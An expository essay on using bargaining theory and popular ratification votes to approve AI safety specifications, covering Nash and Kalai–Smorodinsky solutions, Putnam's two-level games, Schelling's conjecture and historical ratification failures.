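# Popular ratification of negotiated settlements as a model for approving bargained AI rules

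## Bargaining over rules first, voting on them afterwards

Popular ratification of a negotiated settlement makes rules in two steps. A small number of parties first bargain until they agree on a text, called the settlement. A larger body, called the ratifier, then accepts or rejects the text as a whole but cannot amend it. This decision is called ratification, and the ratifier may be an electorate, a union's membership or a legislature. Voters in Northern Ireland approved a peace agreement this way in 1998, and voters in Colombia rejected one in 2016. Countries also use the procedure for constitutions, and unions use it for labour contracts.

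Rules for artificial intelligence are a newer candidate for public ratification. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a few decision-makers now make most of the consequential design choices in AI development, although the effects reach nearly everyone. A public vote on rules worked out by a smaller group would be one way to give more people a say without asking millions to draft a technical document.

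Ratification leaves the drafting of an agreement to negotiators and gives the people they represent a veto over the result. A labour contract shows how this differs from similar procedures. Suppose a union's negotiators and an employer agree on pay, hours and pensions. In plain bargaining, their signatures bind everyone, so the members have no influence after choosing their negotiators. In a vote on open alternatives, the union might instead let members rank four possible contracts. The members' rankings and the counting rule determine the winner, and the employer may never have agreed to that contract. In a consultation, the union surveys its members and then signs whatever it thinks best.

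A ratification vote gives members only a narrow veto. A member who likes the pay rise but hates the pension clause can only vote on the two together, and the negotiators decide what goes into the package. People who study peace talks make similar distinctions. Inclusive Peace (2021) lists a place at the negotiating table, observer status, consultation and public decision-making as separate forms of participation, and a single peace process may use several.

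For AI systems, Bachmann and colleagues contrast a simple yes-or-no vote, held before anyone builds the system, with a more demanding process in which stakeholders jointly set the measurements and thresholds the finished system must meet. Neither amounts to ratifying a settlement, because the vote is not on a negotiated text and the thresholds bind without a vote on the whole set. Combining the two would apply the two-step procedure to AI, with a formal procedure producing the thresholds and a vote then accepting or rejecting them.

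### What a safety specification contains

A formal safety specification is the kind of AI rule that best fits such a procedure. It states mathematically which behaviours of an AI system are acceptable, so that engineers can check the system against it. Such specifications are central to a family of approaches that David Dalrymple and colleagues named "guaranteed safe AI" in a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, lists that paper among the works behind the programme.

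An AI controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid illustrates the scheme's three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the controller's actions affect the grid, including what happens to the voltage when it switches a line and how often storms knock out a substation. The specification states which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the controller meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

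That proviso matters a great deal, because a flawless proof protects nobody if the model of the grid is inaccurate or if the controller meets a specification nobody wanted. Ammann expects the problem to grow as AI systems take over finding proofs, because trust will then rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully.

Ammann's own example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, measured against what would have happened had the system done nothing. For the grid, one way to write it is

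P(blackout | controller acts) − P(blackout | controller does nothing) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number, say one in ten thousand per year. Once somebody has fixed every term, whether the controller complies is a technical question. Fixing the terms is another matter:

- Somebody has to say what counts as a blackout. Ten dark minutes in a suburb and two days without power at a hospital could fall under the same word.
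- "Doing nothing" needs a meaning. It might be the human operators carrying on as before, or the old software, or no control at all, and against a bad enough baseline a dangerous controller looks fine.
- Rare disasters and frequent small accidents need some rate of exchange. A system that kills one person a year has the same average toll as one that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years. Some people would treat the two alike, and others would refuse the second outright. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation use "societal risk curves" for this purpose, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill.
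- Then there is ε itself, along with the question of who bears the remaining risk. A cap on the total is compatible with loading nearly all of it onto one district.

Engineering alone could not answer any of these questions. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the leading AI developers have set their danger thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and the thresholds differ in scope, precision and the risks they address. The developers differ even though they have similar products and expertise. Members of the public, who would bear the risks without sharing the profits, probably differ more. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats human disagreement over how AI should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" that institutions can manage but never remove, and gives voting as an example of a method that people already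 accept.

For choosing a single number, Bachmann and colleagues suggest rules based on the median. If five stakeholders propose caps of 1, 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 in a million, the median is 50, and the last stakeholder gains nothing by exaggerating to 100,000 because the median stays the same. A real specification has many terms, however, and stakeholders care about them unequally. Bachmann and colleagues know of no existing work on choosing the measurements and thresholds jointly, with guarantees of fairness. The median also doesn't reflect how much each cap matters to each stakeholder. A hospital might give up a great deal elsewhere for a stricter limit on long outages, while a factory hardly minds either way, and bargaining lets them find and make that kind of trade.

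### The British programme and its bargaining strand

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that Parliament created to fund ambitious research, made the most explicit request for a mathematics of such bargains. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to build "gatekeepers", which contain a world model and safety specifications and keep other AI agents within those specifications. One strand, sociotechnical integration, dealt with who should decide the specifications.

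ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from October of that year, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for this strand. It asked for tools to help representative groups deliberate about acceptable risk and, separately, for "quantitative bargaining solutions" to cope with "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". The word "irreconcilable" implies that ARIA did not expect deliberation to bring everyone round to one view. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six teams it funded. Markus Brill's project at the University of Warwick applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to aggregating safety preferences. Aviv Ovadya's project at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberative specifications.

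The programme then changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said ARIA had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected by then. He now expected many of the abilities the team was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway. According to Ammann's plan of May 2026, ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, made cybersecurity its first field of application, and now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027.

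Ammann's central request for the sociotechnical strand is still "quantitative bargaining solutions", now with the harder condition that they work when information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain. The search for a way to bargain over specifications has outlasted the plan for gatekeepers to enforce them. The new priorities may leave less to bargain over in the short run. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, and people are likely to disagree less about what a firewall should do than about how much catastrophic risk to tolerate.

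### What a bargaining solution computes

In economics, a bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from all those the parties could reach. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the rule's two inputs in their standard form. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that some agreement would produce. The disagreement point, written (d₁, d₂), is what each party is assumed to receive if they reach no agreement.

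The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. Among the feasible agreements that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff, it selects the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs, in units of utility, under the agreement.

Suppose two parties are dividing £100. Each values money in proportion to the amount, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If one takes £x, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), which is 2,100 for a 70/30 split and 2,400 for 60/40. The product is highest, at 2,500, when they split the money equally.

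Suppose the first party would receive £20 even without a deal. The product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), which peaks at 60/40, where each side gains £40 over what it would otherwise have had. The first party gets more because it would do better without a deal. An AI specification therefore depends heavily on what the modeller assumes would happen if the talks broke down. If the developer would simply deploy its system on its own terms, its disagreement payoff is high and the specification shifts in its favour. If no one may deploy without an agreed specification, the specification shifts towards the other parties. The disagreement point concerns only the bargaining parties, and it may differ from the fallback, which is what takes effect, or what people believe will take effect, if the ratifiers vote No.

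Multiplying the gains looks arbitrary, but Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, began with conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. No other feasible agreement should be better for both parties. If the situation is perfectly symmetrical, they should gain equally. Changing the units used to measure one party's utility should make no difference. And if the parties would choose an agreement from a list of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

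Only the product rule meets all four conditions. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then give the parties more than 2 in total. If one did, a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1, and that step would be feasible because the parties can agree to draw lots between the two agreements. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetrical region whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that region, the first two conditions select (1, 1). By the last condition, (1, 1) remains the choice when the options outside the feasible set are removed.

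Nash's worked example resembles a real settlement more than a division of money does, because it involves a package. Bill and Jack own nine small objects and value each one differently. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. If a third person could amend the deal to let Jack keep the knife, then by Nash's figures Bill's gain would drop to 6 and Jack's would rise to 7. Both would still come out ahead, but Bill never agreed to that bargain. This is the main reason for limiting ratifiers to a Yes or No vote.

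The rule extends to more than two parties by multiplying everyone's gains together. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use that product as one way to state the ideal that AI systems should approximate when a decision affects people with conflicting interests. They concede that people usually cannot work out what ideal bargainers would agree to in complicated cases. This is because Nash assumed highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and a developer, a regulator and a patients' association do not meet those assumptions.

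Other rules exist, and the choice between them affects who gets what. The main rival is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. It drops Nash's condition about struck-out options. In its place comes a requirement that a party whose possibilities improve should not end up with less. Write b₁ and b₂ for the most each party could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than its disagreement payoff. The solution is the efficient agreement at which both parties obtain the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

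(u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂)

When the parties are dividing the £100 and get nothing without a deal, this rule also gives 50/50. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) proves that, with each party's gains scaled from 0 to 1, no two-party problem makes the two rules differ more than this one. The second party can have its full 1 as long as the first takes no more than ½, but loses two units for every further unit the first takes. Nash's rule gives the first party ½ and the second 1, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each of them ⅔. Steinerberger comments that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule ignores the second party's advantage, while Nash's perhaps gives it too much weight.

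Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's also treat risk-averse parties differently, which matters when the bargain is about safety. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two agents divide a pie. One is indifferent to risk, and the other is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its share. The risk-averse agent gets one third of the pie under Nash's rule and about 38 per cent under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. This result may not carry over to AI specifications, because a specification is not divided like a pie and the people most afraid of an AI accident may have little to fear from a breakdown in the talks. Still, Nash's rule, for all its elegance, can give cautious parties less. Steinerberger also cites some experimental evidence that people prefer outcomes nearer to Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If voters share that preference, a specification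 produced by Nash's rule could be harder to ratify.

### Two claims to authority

The usual reason given for obeying a bargain is mutual benefit. Levine and colleagues describe a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties join freely, without being deceived, manipulated or coerced, because each expects to do better under it than with its best alternative. On this view, the agreement's authority comes from the parties' consent, so it binds only them.

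A rule approved by vote gets its legitimacy from the public's authorisation. *Deliberative Constitutional Referendums in Deeply Divided Societies* (2023) argues that people will regard a new constitutional settlement as democratically legitimate only to the extent that they consent to it. This does not require every voter to gain. A majority can authorise a rule that leaves some people worse off than they were, which a bargain among the same people would rule out.

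Bargaining first and voting afterwards tries to combine the authority of a negotiated agreement with that of a popular vote, but the two can conflict. A specification might benefit the developer, the regulator and the hospital that negotiated it, and still lose the vote because the people living along the power lines had no seat in the talks. Another might win 60 per cent of the vote and leave a minority below its disagreement point. Ammann's stated goal for the British programme is specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", whereas a referendum records what people endorse on a particular day, after whatever reflection the campaign allowed. Negotiators who expect a vote also have a reason to write a text that can pass, which may not be the one they would otherwise have chosen.

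## How a ratification requirement changes the bargain

A negotiator who needs a vote at home must satisfy both the other side at the table and the members or voters who will decide on the text. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) called this a two-level game. He wrote mainly about governments but meant the idea to apply also to unions and employers, and to the leaders of parties in a coalition. At Level I, the negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents discuss separately whether to ratify it. Both sides have to ratify the same text, so if one side changes it, that counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts the change.

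A ratification vote influences the talks long before it takes place. Negotiators sound out their constituents and drop proposals that seem unlikely to pass, and sometimes they abandon the whole deal. Putnam mentions an arms-for-hostages exchange that the American and Iranian governments both seemed to want, but the talks collapsed as soon as they became public.

### The ratifiable set

The ratifiable set, which Putnam calls the "win-set", contains every agreement that would gain the necessary majority in a plain yes-or-no vote. Two sides can complete a deal only if their sets overlap, so larger sets make agreement more likely. But a larger set also weakens a negotiator, because the other side can push for worse terms knowing that the negotiator's constituents will still accept them.

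Putnam illustrates both effects with two sides, X and Y, bargaining over something that one can gain only at the other's expense. If Y raises the majority it needs for ratification, the deals worst for Y can no longer be ratified, and the remaining range is better for Y. If Y then requires unanimity, there may be no deal that both sides would ratify, in which case the talks end in deadlock.

How many deals constituents would ratify depends on more than the voting rule. Constituents who lose little when there is no agreement will reject more of the deals on offer. It also matters whether they want the same things. In most wage talks, members all want higher pay and differ only over how far to risk a strike, so each extra concession from the employer makes ratification more likely. When constituents disagree about the content of the deal, a concession that wins some votes loses others.

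Disagreement among constituents about which agreement they want can make a deal easier to reach, as an example of Putnam's shows. There are two possible agreements, A and B. Of the constituents, 45 per cent would accept A but prefer no agreement to B, and another 45 per cent would accept B but prefer no agreement to A. The last 10 per cent prefer B but would accept either. Each agreement would pass with 55 per cent, so the negotiator can sign whichever one the other side prefers. If 90 per cent had been willing to accept only A, B could not have passed. A public split over how to regulate AI might therefore leave its negotiators with more agreements they could get ratified than a united public would.

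### Schelling's conjecture

Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by being unable to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

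Constituents can bind a negotiator as the bet does. Schelling describes union officials who want $2 an hour and expect the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade the members that the employer can afford $2 and that any negotiator who fails to get close to it is incompetent. The officials then can't accept much less even if they want to, and the employer can see this. A government gains the same advantage when a law limits what it may concede and the legislature will not meet in time to change the law.

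According to what political scientists now call the Schelling conjecture, a negotiator whose constituents will reject poor terms gets better ones. American negotiators openly used the risk of rejection as a tactic in the Panama Canal talks. According to Putnam, the Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable, and President Carter warned their leader that further American concessions would endanger ratification.

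The most useful claim a negotiator can make is that the proposed deal will certainly be ratified but one slightly better for the other side probably won't be. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Carter persuaded the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that ending American oil price controls at once was politically impossible but that ending them by 1981 was feasible. A negotiator may also exaggerate, and the other side usually knows less about his constituents than he does.

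Schelling saw that the tactic could backfire. If each side binds itself before hearing that the other has done the same, they end up with incompatible commitments and no deal. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models this contest. In the model, backing down from a demand is costly, and the size of the demand determines how well a party can commit to it. As the cost of backing down becomes very high, the model predicts the Kalai bargaining solution, which keeps the parties' gains in a fixed proportion to each other and is different from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, though the model also allows for delay.

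### Dividing 100 points

Suppose two groups, A and B, divide 100 points, and their negotiators get 0 without a deal. Each negotiator values a deal in proportion to the points it gives his or her group. Each member will vote Yes only if the group's share meets that member's minimum. In each group, these minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 80 points.

A share of 20 points would therefore win a quarter of the group's votes, and a share of 80 would win them all. A simple majority needs 40 points, ignoring the single vote that breaks a tie, and a three-quarters majority needs 60.

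Both bargaining solutions assume that the feasible set is convex, which means that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. A ratification rule leaves a gap in the set, because a deal that gives A 30 points may fail while both no deal and a deal that gives A 40 remain possible. We must fill this gap before applying the solutions. We can do so by letting the negotiators draw lots between deals that would pass, or between such a deal and no deal, and counting the average payoff.

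| Who must ratify | Deals that can pass | Nash result (A/B) | Kalai–Smorodinsky result (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Any | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| A, by simple majority | A gets at least 40 | 50/50 | 62.5/37.5 |
| A, by three quarters | A gets at least 60 | 60/40 | 71.4/28.6 |
| Both, by simple majority | A gets 40 to 60 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| A by three quarters, B by simple majority | Only 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
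| Both, by three quarters | None | No deal | No deal |

If A's share is a, Nash's product is a(100 − a), which again peaks at 50. When A needs only a simple majority, the result doesn't change, because 50 is above the required 40. When A needs three quarters, every deal that gives A less than 60 is ruled out. The product falls as a rises above 50, so among the remaining deals it is highest at 60/40.

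Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also depends on the most each side could get, which was 100 for each without a vote. Once A's members need 40 points, the most B can hope for is 60, while A could still in principle get 100. Both sides must get the same fraction of their maximum:

a / 100 = (100 − a) / 60

which gives a = 62.5. A gains 12.5 points from a requirement that the equal split would have met anyway.

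If both groups demand three quarters, they need 120 points between them and have only 100. An equal split would win the support of only 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, of each group, so both would reject it. When both groups use the same threshold, a deal is possible only if that threshold is no higher than 62.5 per cent. Even two thirds would be too high, since each group would then need just over 53 points. Under Nash's rule, if only one group demands three quarters, it benefits, but if both do, neither gets anything.

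### What the independence axiom implies

The two solutions differ because of Nash's independence axiom, under which striking out other options does not change the choice if the original choice is still available. A ratification rule strikes out every agreement that the ratifiers would reject. It therefore changes the Nash result only if they would reject the agreement that Nash's rule would have chosen without a vote.

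Schelling conjectured that a negotiator can gain from having constituents who are hard to satisfy. Under Nash's rule, this holds only if those constituents would have rejected the deal the negotiator would otherwise have reached. Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped the independence axiom, so under their rule a vote can help a group by ruling out outcomes that nobody expected to reach. If an aggregation procedure used Nash's rule to write an AI specification, adding a vote would change the specification only if voters would have rejected it. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the procedure might have to change even a specification that would have passed.

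The argument assumes that the vote does not alter the disagreement point, that the negotiators know what their ratifiers would accept, and that the ratifiers judge each text against a fixed standard. If a developer loses the freedom to deploy without public approval, for instance, its disagreement payoff falls, which shifts the Nash result whether or not the old specification would have passed.

*Wage bargaining and employment revisited* (Haake, 2022) shows that under Nash's rule, a bargain over wages and employment can be split into two single-issue bargains. Solving them separately gives the same result as solving them together, and the same independence axiom is crucial to this result. Haake expects this property to make real negotiations easier.

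### Supermajorities and constraints on both sides

In the 100-point example, everyone knows the members' standards. The formal models of ratification differ mostly in who has to ratify, what the parties know about each other, and what the members care about.

Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, ask how a large group can make sure that the agent bargaining for it brings back a satisfactory deal. The parties divide a surplus, and each member cares only about his or her own share. A group that adopts a supermajority rule can obtain more of the surplus, as group A did by moving from a simple majority to three quarters. But the group also risks having a minority reject a deal that would have benefited it. If A's negotiator brought back 55 points, nearly 69 per cent of the members would approve, which is short of three quarters, so the other 31 per cent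 would defeat the deal.

Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, objected that most earlier models constrained only one side, and his model constrains both. If one negotiator has a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. This result fits the fifth row of the table, where A needs three quarters, B needs half, and A gets 60.

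Tarar's result weakens when the parties have incomplete information, and the exact opposite of Schelling's conjecture can occur. There is also an equilibrium in which the parties take so long to agree that both do worse than they would have with no constraints. A high constraint sometimes keeps part of its advantage, so incomplete information does not refute the conjecture outright, but it makes adding a hard ratification requirement purely for leverage unwise.

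### Competition within a group

The members in the 100-point example care about their group's total, but often they care more about how it is divided among them. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) model two groups that bargain over a fixed surplus and may differ in size and in the majority they require. In their model, a group's size doesn't affect its total share, but larger groups divide their share less equally. A higher majority threshold increases a group's total share and spreads it more equally among the members.

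Sethi explains the mechanism in the Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*. Suppose Canada is negotiating a treaty that the US Senate must approve, and each state's senators count as one vote. If a simple majority is enough, Canada can offer a deal that is good for 26 states and bad for the other 24. Each state knows Canada could leave it out, so the states compete to be among the 26 and accept less. Under a two-thirds rule, Canada has to satisfy 34 states and is less able to play them off against one another.

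Sethi and Yoo find that delegation has the opposite effect. In their model, a group that delegates lets only a committee of its members influence its proposals. The other members know they can't shape a better deal later, so they accept a worse one now. The group gets less in total and its members' shares become more unequal, though less so when the committee is larger.

The 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico illustrates how a ratification requirement can change a bargain. The United States received more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and gave Mexico more from the Colorado River, which mostly supplied farmers in California. The Senate had delegated important parts of the negotiation to its Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, Tom Connally, came from Texas. The treaty still needed votes from 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico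 could go in favouring one state over the others.

This model is the most directly relevant to an AI safety specification that lets some places or groups carry more of the risk than others. A developer that needed approval from half the affected districts could offer strong protection to just over half and leave the remaining risk with the others. A higher threshold would make that harder. The surplus in the model is fixed, but a strict safety rule may change how much there is to share.

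### Ratifiers who hold out for a better deal

In Putnam's theory, ratifiers compare the agreement with having no agreement, and approve it if it is better. Humphreys (2007), in *Strategic Ratification*, points out that a No vote often reopens the talks, so a ratifier might reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. Putnam mentions this possibility in a footnote, suggesting that it may explain Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's position on the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but he leaves it out of his theory.

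Humphreys's model has two negotiators and one ratifier. The negotiators take turns making proposals, which may cover several issues at once. If the other negotiator accepts a proposal, it goes to the ratifier. If either that negotiator or the ratifier rejects it, bargaining continues in the next round. All three players prefer any agreement to permanent disagreement, and prefer an agreement sooner rather than later. Every possible deal is therefore in Putnam's ratifiable set, so on his account the ratifier should make no difference.

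The ratifier matters whenever he would rather reject one negotiator's usual offer and wait a round for the other's. In most such cases, the negotiator whose offer he prefers gets a better deal than she would without him, and the opposing negotiator gets a worse one. If a negotiator's own constituents tend to favour her proposals, this result supports Schelling's conjecture that needing ratification at home can strengthen a negotiator's position, even where the usual explanation for it doesn't apply.

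The ratifier's patience accounts for much of its effect on the bargain. Humphreys considers two negotiators dividing a dollar, with a ratifier who receives a small fraction of the second negotiator's share. If each negotiator values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now, and the first makes the opening offer, the second gets 47 cents without a ratifier. With a ratifier who values the next round's dollar at 99 cents, the second negotiator's side gets 91 cents under Humphreys's formula. The first negotiator is in effect bargaining with the more patient ratifier and can ignore the second negotiator. A ratifier who received nothing from either side's share would have no reason to hold out and would not affect the division.

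A ratifier can also leave both negotiators worse off. In Humphreys's example, two negotiators bargain over two issues, and both are so impatient that each would accept the other's favourite deal rather than wait. The ratifier is patient and wants more on both issues. To win his approval, the second negotiator gives way on the issue that matters less to her, which is the one on which the first negotiator most dislikes change. The first negotiator's payoff drops from 9 to 8.3 and the second's from 10 to 9.7. Such cases arise only when the negotiators are very impatient and there is little scope for compromise between them.

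Humphreys's result limits the lesson from the independence axiom. In that analysis, the vote only removed deals from a list and did not affect a deal that could pass. A ratifier who can reject a deal and expect another offer is closer to a third bargainer. If a No vote is final, the ratifier has no later offer to wait for, and the simpler analysis applies.

*In the Shadow of Elections (2023)* examines negotiators who face an election in which voters judge candidates by what they are likely to do in future. In this setting, hawkish negotiators may reject deals that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, they even accept worse terms than a dove would.

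### When negotiators misjudge their ratifiers

If negotiators knew exactly what would pass, they would never submit a text that would fail. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and the ratifiers refuse to carry it out.

On 1 March 2003, the Turkish parliament rejected a military agreement with the United States that would have allowed 62,000 American troops through south-eastern Turkey to open a northern front against Iraq. *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris, 2010) describes how little either government expected this. Turkey had already prepared its ports, and ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were waiting in the eastern Mediterranean. On 6 February, the same parliament had let American advance teams in to modernise Turkish ports and airports, a vote that the head of the Turkish negotiating team later wrote had misled both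 sides.

The agreement's opponents had well-known objections. They thought it involved too many troops, gave too few guarantees about the future of the Iraqi Kurds and offered too little compensation for the economic losses that Turkey expected. The United States had to change its war plans at the last minute, and the Turkish government talked of submitting the deal again.

Kibris quotes Peter Evans, who reviewed a set of case studies of two-level games in 1993. Evans found that negotiators often misjudged the politics on both sides, and he found no evidence that they judged their own side's politics substantially better than the other side's.

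Asking ratifiers in advance what they want may not help. Kibris's model puts policies on a line, with the foreign government's ideal at −1, the domestic government's at 0 and the status quo at 1. Parliament's ideal lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and only parliament knows where. It therefore wants some cooperation, but less than its own government does. Parliament first declares its position publicly. The two governments then reach the deal given by Nash's rule, allowing for the chance of rejection. Parliament accepts the deal if it is at least as close to its ideal as the status quo is.

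Suppose parliament's true ideal is 0.6. If it reported this honestly and the governments believed it, they would agree on 0.2. That deal is 0.4 away from parliament's ideal, the same distance as the status quo, so it would barely pass. If parliament instead claimed an ideal of 0.8 and the governments believed it, they would offer 0.6, its true ideal. Parliaments that are sceptical of the deal therefore have a reason to exaggerate, which gives the governments a reason to disbelieve them. Kibris proves that in equilibrium parliament's declaration conveys no information.

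In this model, if the domestic government is risk-neutral, the two governments agree on the domestic government's ideal, 0, and parliament rejects the deal half the time. If the domestic government is more cautious, with dissatisfaction that grows with the square of the distance from its ideal, the deal moves to 0.2 and the chance of rejection falls to 40 per cent. A hawkish parliament would therefore prefer a cautious government to negotiate for it, although risk aversion usually weakens a bargainer under Nash's rule.

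Uncertainty doesn't always lead to failure. Suppose group A in the 100-point example needs a three-quarters majority, but both negotiators know only that winning it takes between 50 and 70 points, with every value equally likely. The 60/40 deal would fail half the time. If we multiply both gains by the chance of ratification, the Nash product is highest at 70/30, where the deal is certain to pass. A receives ten points more than when everybody knew the requirement. A's negotiator likes the extra safety because it comes with extra points, whereas both governments in Kibris's model dislike every step towards parliament's position.

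Putnam expected uncertainty about ratification to hurt the side whose ratification is in doubt. A doubtful vote makes the agreement worth less to the other side, which may then demand compensation. It may even pretend to have doubts about the vote in order to get more.

Kibris's strong result about communication depends on parliament having a single decisive group and on only one issue being at stake. A voter answering an opinion poll has much less to gain from exaggerating than a parliamentary faction does. The people writing an AI specification might therefore learn more from polls than from public statements by organised stakeholders, although voters' answers could still change during a campaign.

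### Evidence from real negotiations

The models are hard to test because nobody can observe the agreement that the same negotiators would have reached without a vote. Laboratory experiments could avoid this problem by imposing a ratification rule on some groups of bargainers but not others, but the modelling papers from Haller and Holden to Sethi and Yoo report no such tests. Humphreys describes his predictions about divided and united groups as directly testable, though the support for them so far is mathematical. Most of the evidence about two-level games comes from historical cases.

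Some of those cases favour Schelling's conjecture. Meunier and her co-authors use it to explain why the European Union has often done well in trade negotiations with the United States, arguing that the EU's unusual institutions give its negotiators bargaining power. In the Panama talks, American negotiators used the tactic. In both cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the constraint from other sources of strength, such as market size. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether a tactic was deliberate, intuitive or accidental.

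There is better evidence that failed ratifications affect later bargaining. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs practice known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the promise. Putnam reports that observers widely concluded that foreign governments would be reluctant to negotiate if Congress could take future agreements apart piece by piece. The Trade Act of 1974 therefore guaranteed a yes-or-no vote. It also set up committees through which American industries could follow the negotiations, so that they would understand the consequences of their demands.

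Labour contracts provide evidence on the conjecture's basic assumption that constituents take a harder line than their negotiators. American lawmakers once assumed the reverse. In a speech, Simkin (1967) recalled a widespread belief that union members were more reasonable and less militant than their leaders. The law therefore required the director of the federal mediation service to suggest a secret ballot on the employer's last offer when mediation failed. If the lawmakers had been right, a union leader would have gained nothing in bargaining by warning that the members might reject an offer.

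Simkin's figures came from contracts that union leaders had accepted and members then rejected. Pay was by far the most common cause, a factor in 84 per cent of the rejections. On Putnam's account, a negotiator in this kind of conflict can use the members' demands to get more from the employer. The figures also show that leaders often failed to get enough, or misjudged how much would be enough.

Negotiators can make the same mistake when they adopt an easier rule for themselves than for the ratifiers. Koenig and Slapin (2006) studied the convention that drafted the European Union's constitutional treaty. Earlier treaty revisions had required unanimity among the governments, but the convention used "qualified consensus", which required more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Koenig and Slapin find that this let the delegates make institutional changes that earlier conferences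 had failed to achieve. They suggest that it may also have contributed to the difficulty of ratifying the treaty.

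## What voters compare the settlement with, and what follows a No

In the 100-point example, each member had a minimum share and voted No to anything less. In a real vote, those minimums depend largely on the fallback. A voter who finds a peace agreement mediocre may still approve it if the alternative is war. A majority for Yes therefore shows that most voters preferred the package to the fallback as they understood it. They may still have disliked the package or preferred other agreements that the parties could have reached.

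### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a proposer can gain from this. They had in mind American school boards and similar bodies that need voters' approval for a budget. In their model, one "agenda setter" decides what goes on the ballot, wants to spend as much as possible and needs a simple majority. If voters reject the budget, a fallback set by law takes effect, which might be last year's budget or no money at all.

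In a simple version of the model, budgets run from 0 to 100. Each voter has an ideal budget and dislikes other budgets more the further they are from it, in either direction. Let v be the ideal of the median voter, who has as many voters above as below, and let q be the fallback. If q is lower than v, the median voter will accept any increase that ends up no further above v than q is below it. The largest budget that can pass is therefore

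v + (v − q) = 2v − q

Suppose v is 50. If the fallback is 20, the setter can get 80. If the fallback is 45, the setter can get only 55. If the fallback is 50 or more, no increase can pass.

The median voter, who prefers a budget of 50, gains nothing from the budget of 80, because it is as far from 50 as the fallback of 20. Most voters would prefer 50 to either, but it is not on the ballot. They cannot reject 80 in the hope of a later vote on 50, because the model includes only one vote.

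Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one so expensive that every one of them would have preferred to spend less. A standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size of bridge whatever the condition of the old one, as long as replacing it was worthwhile.

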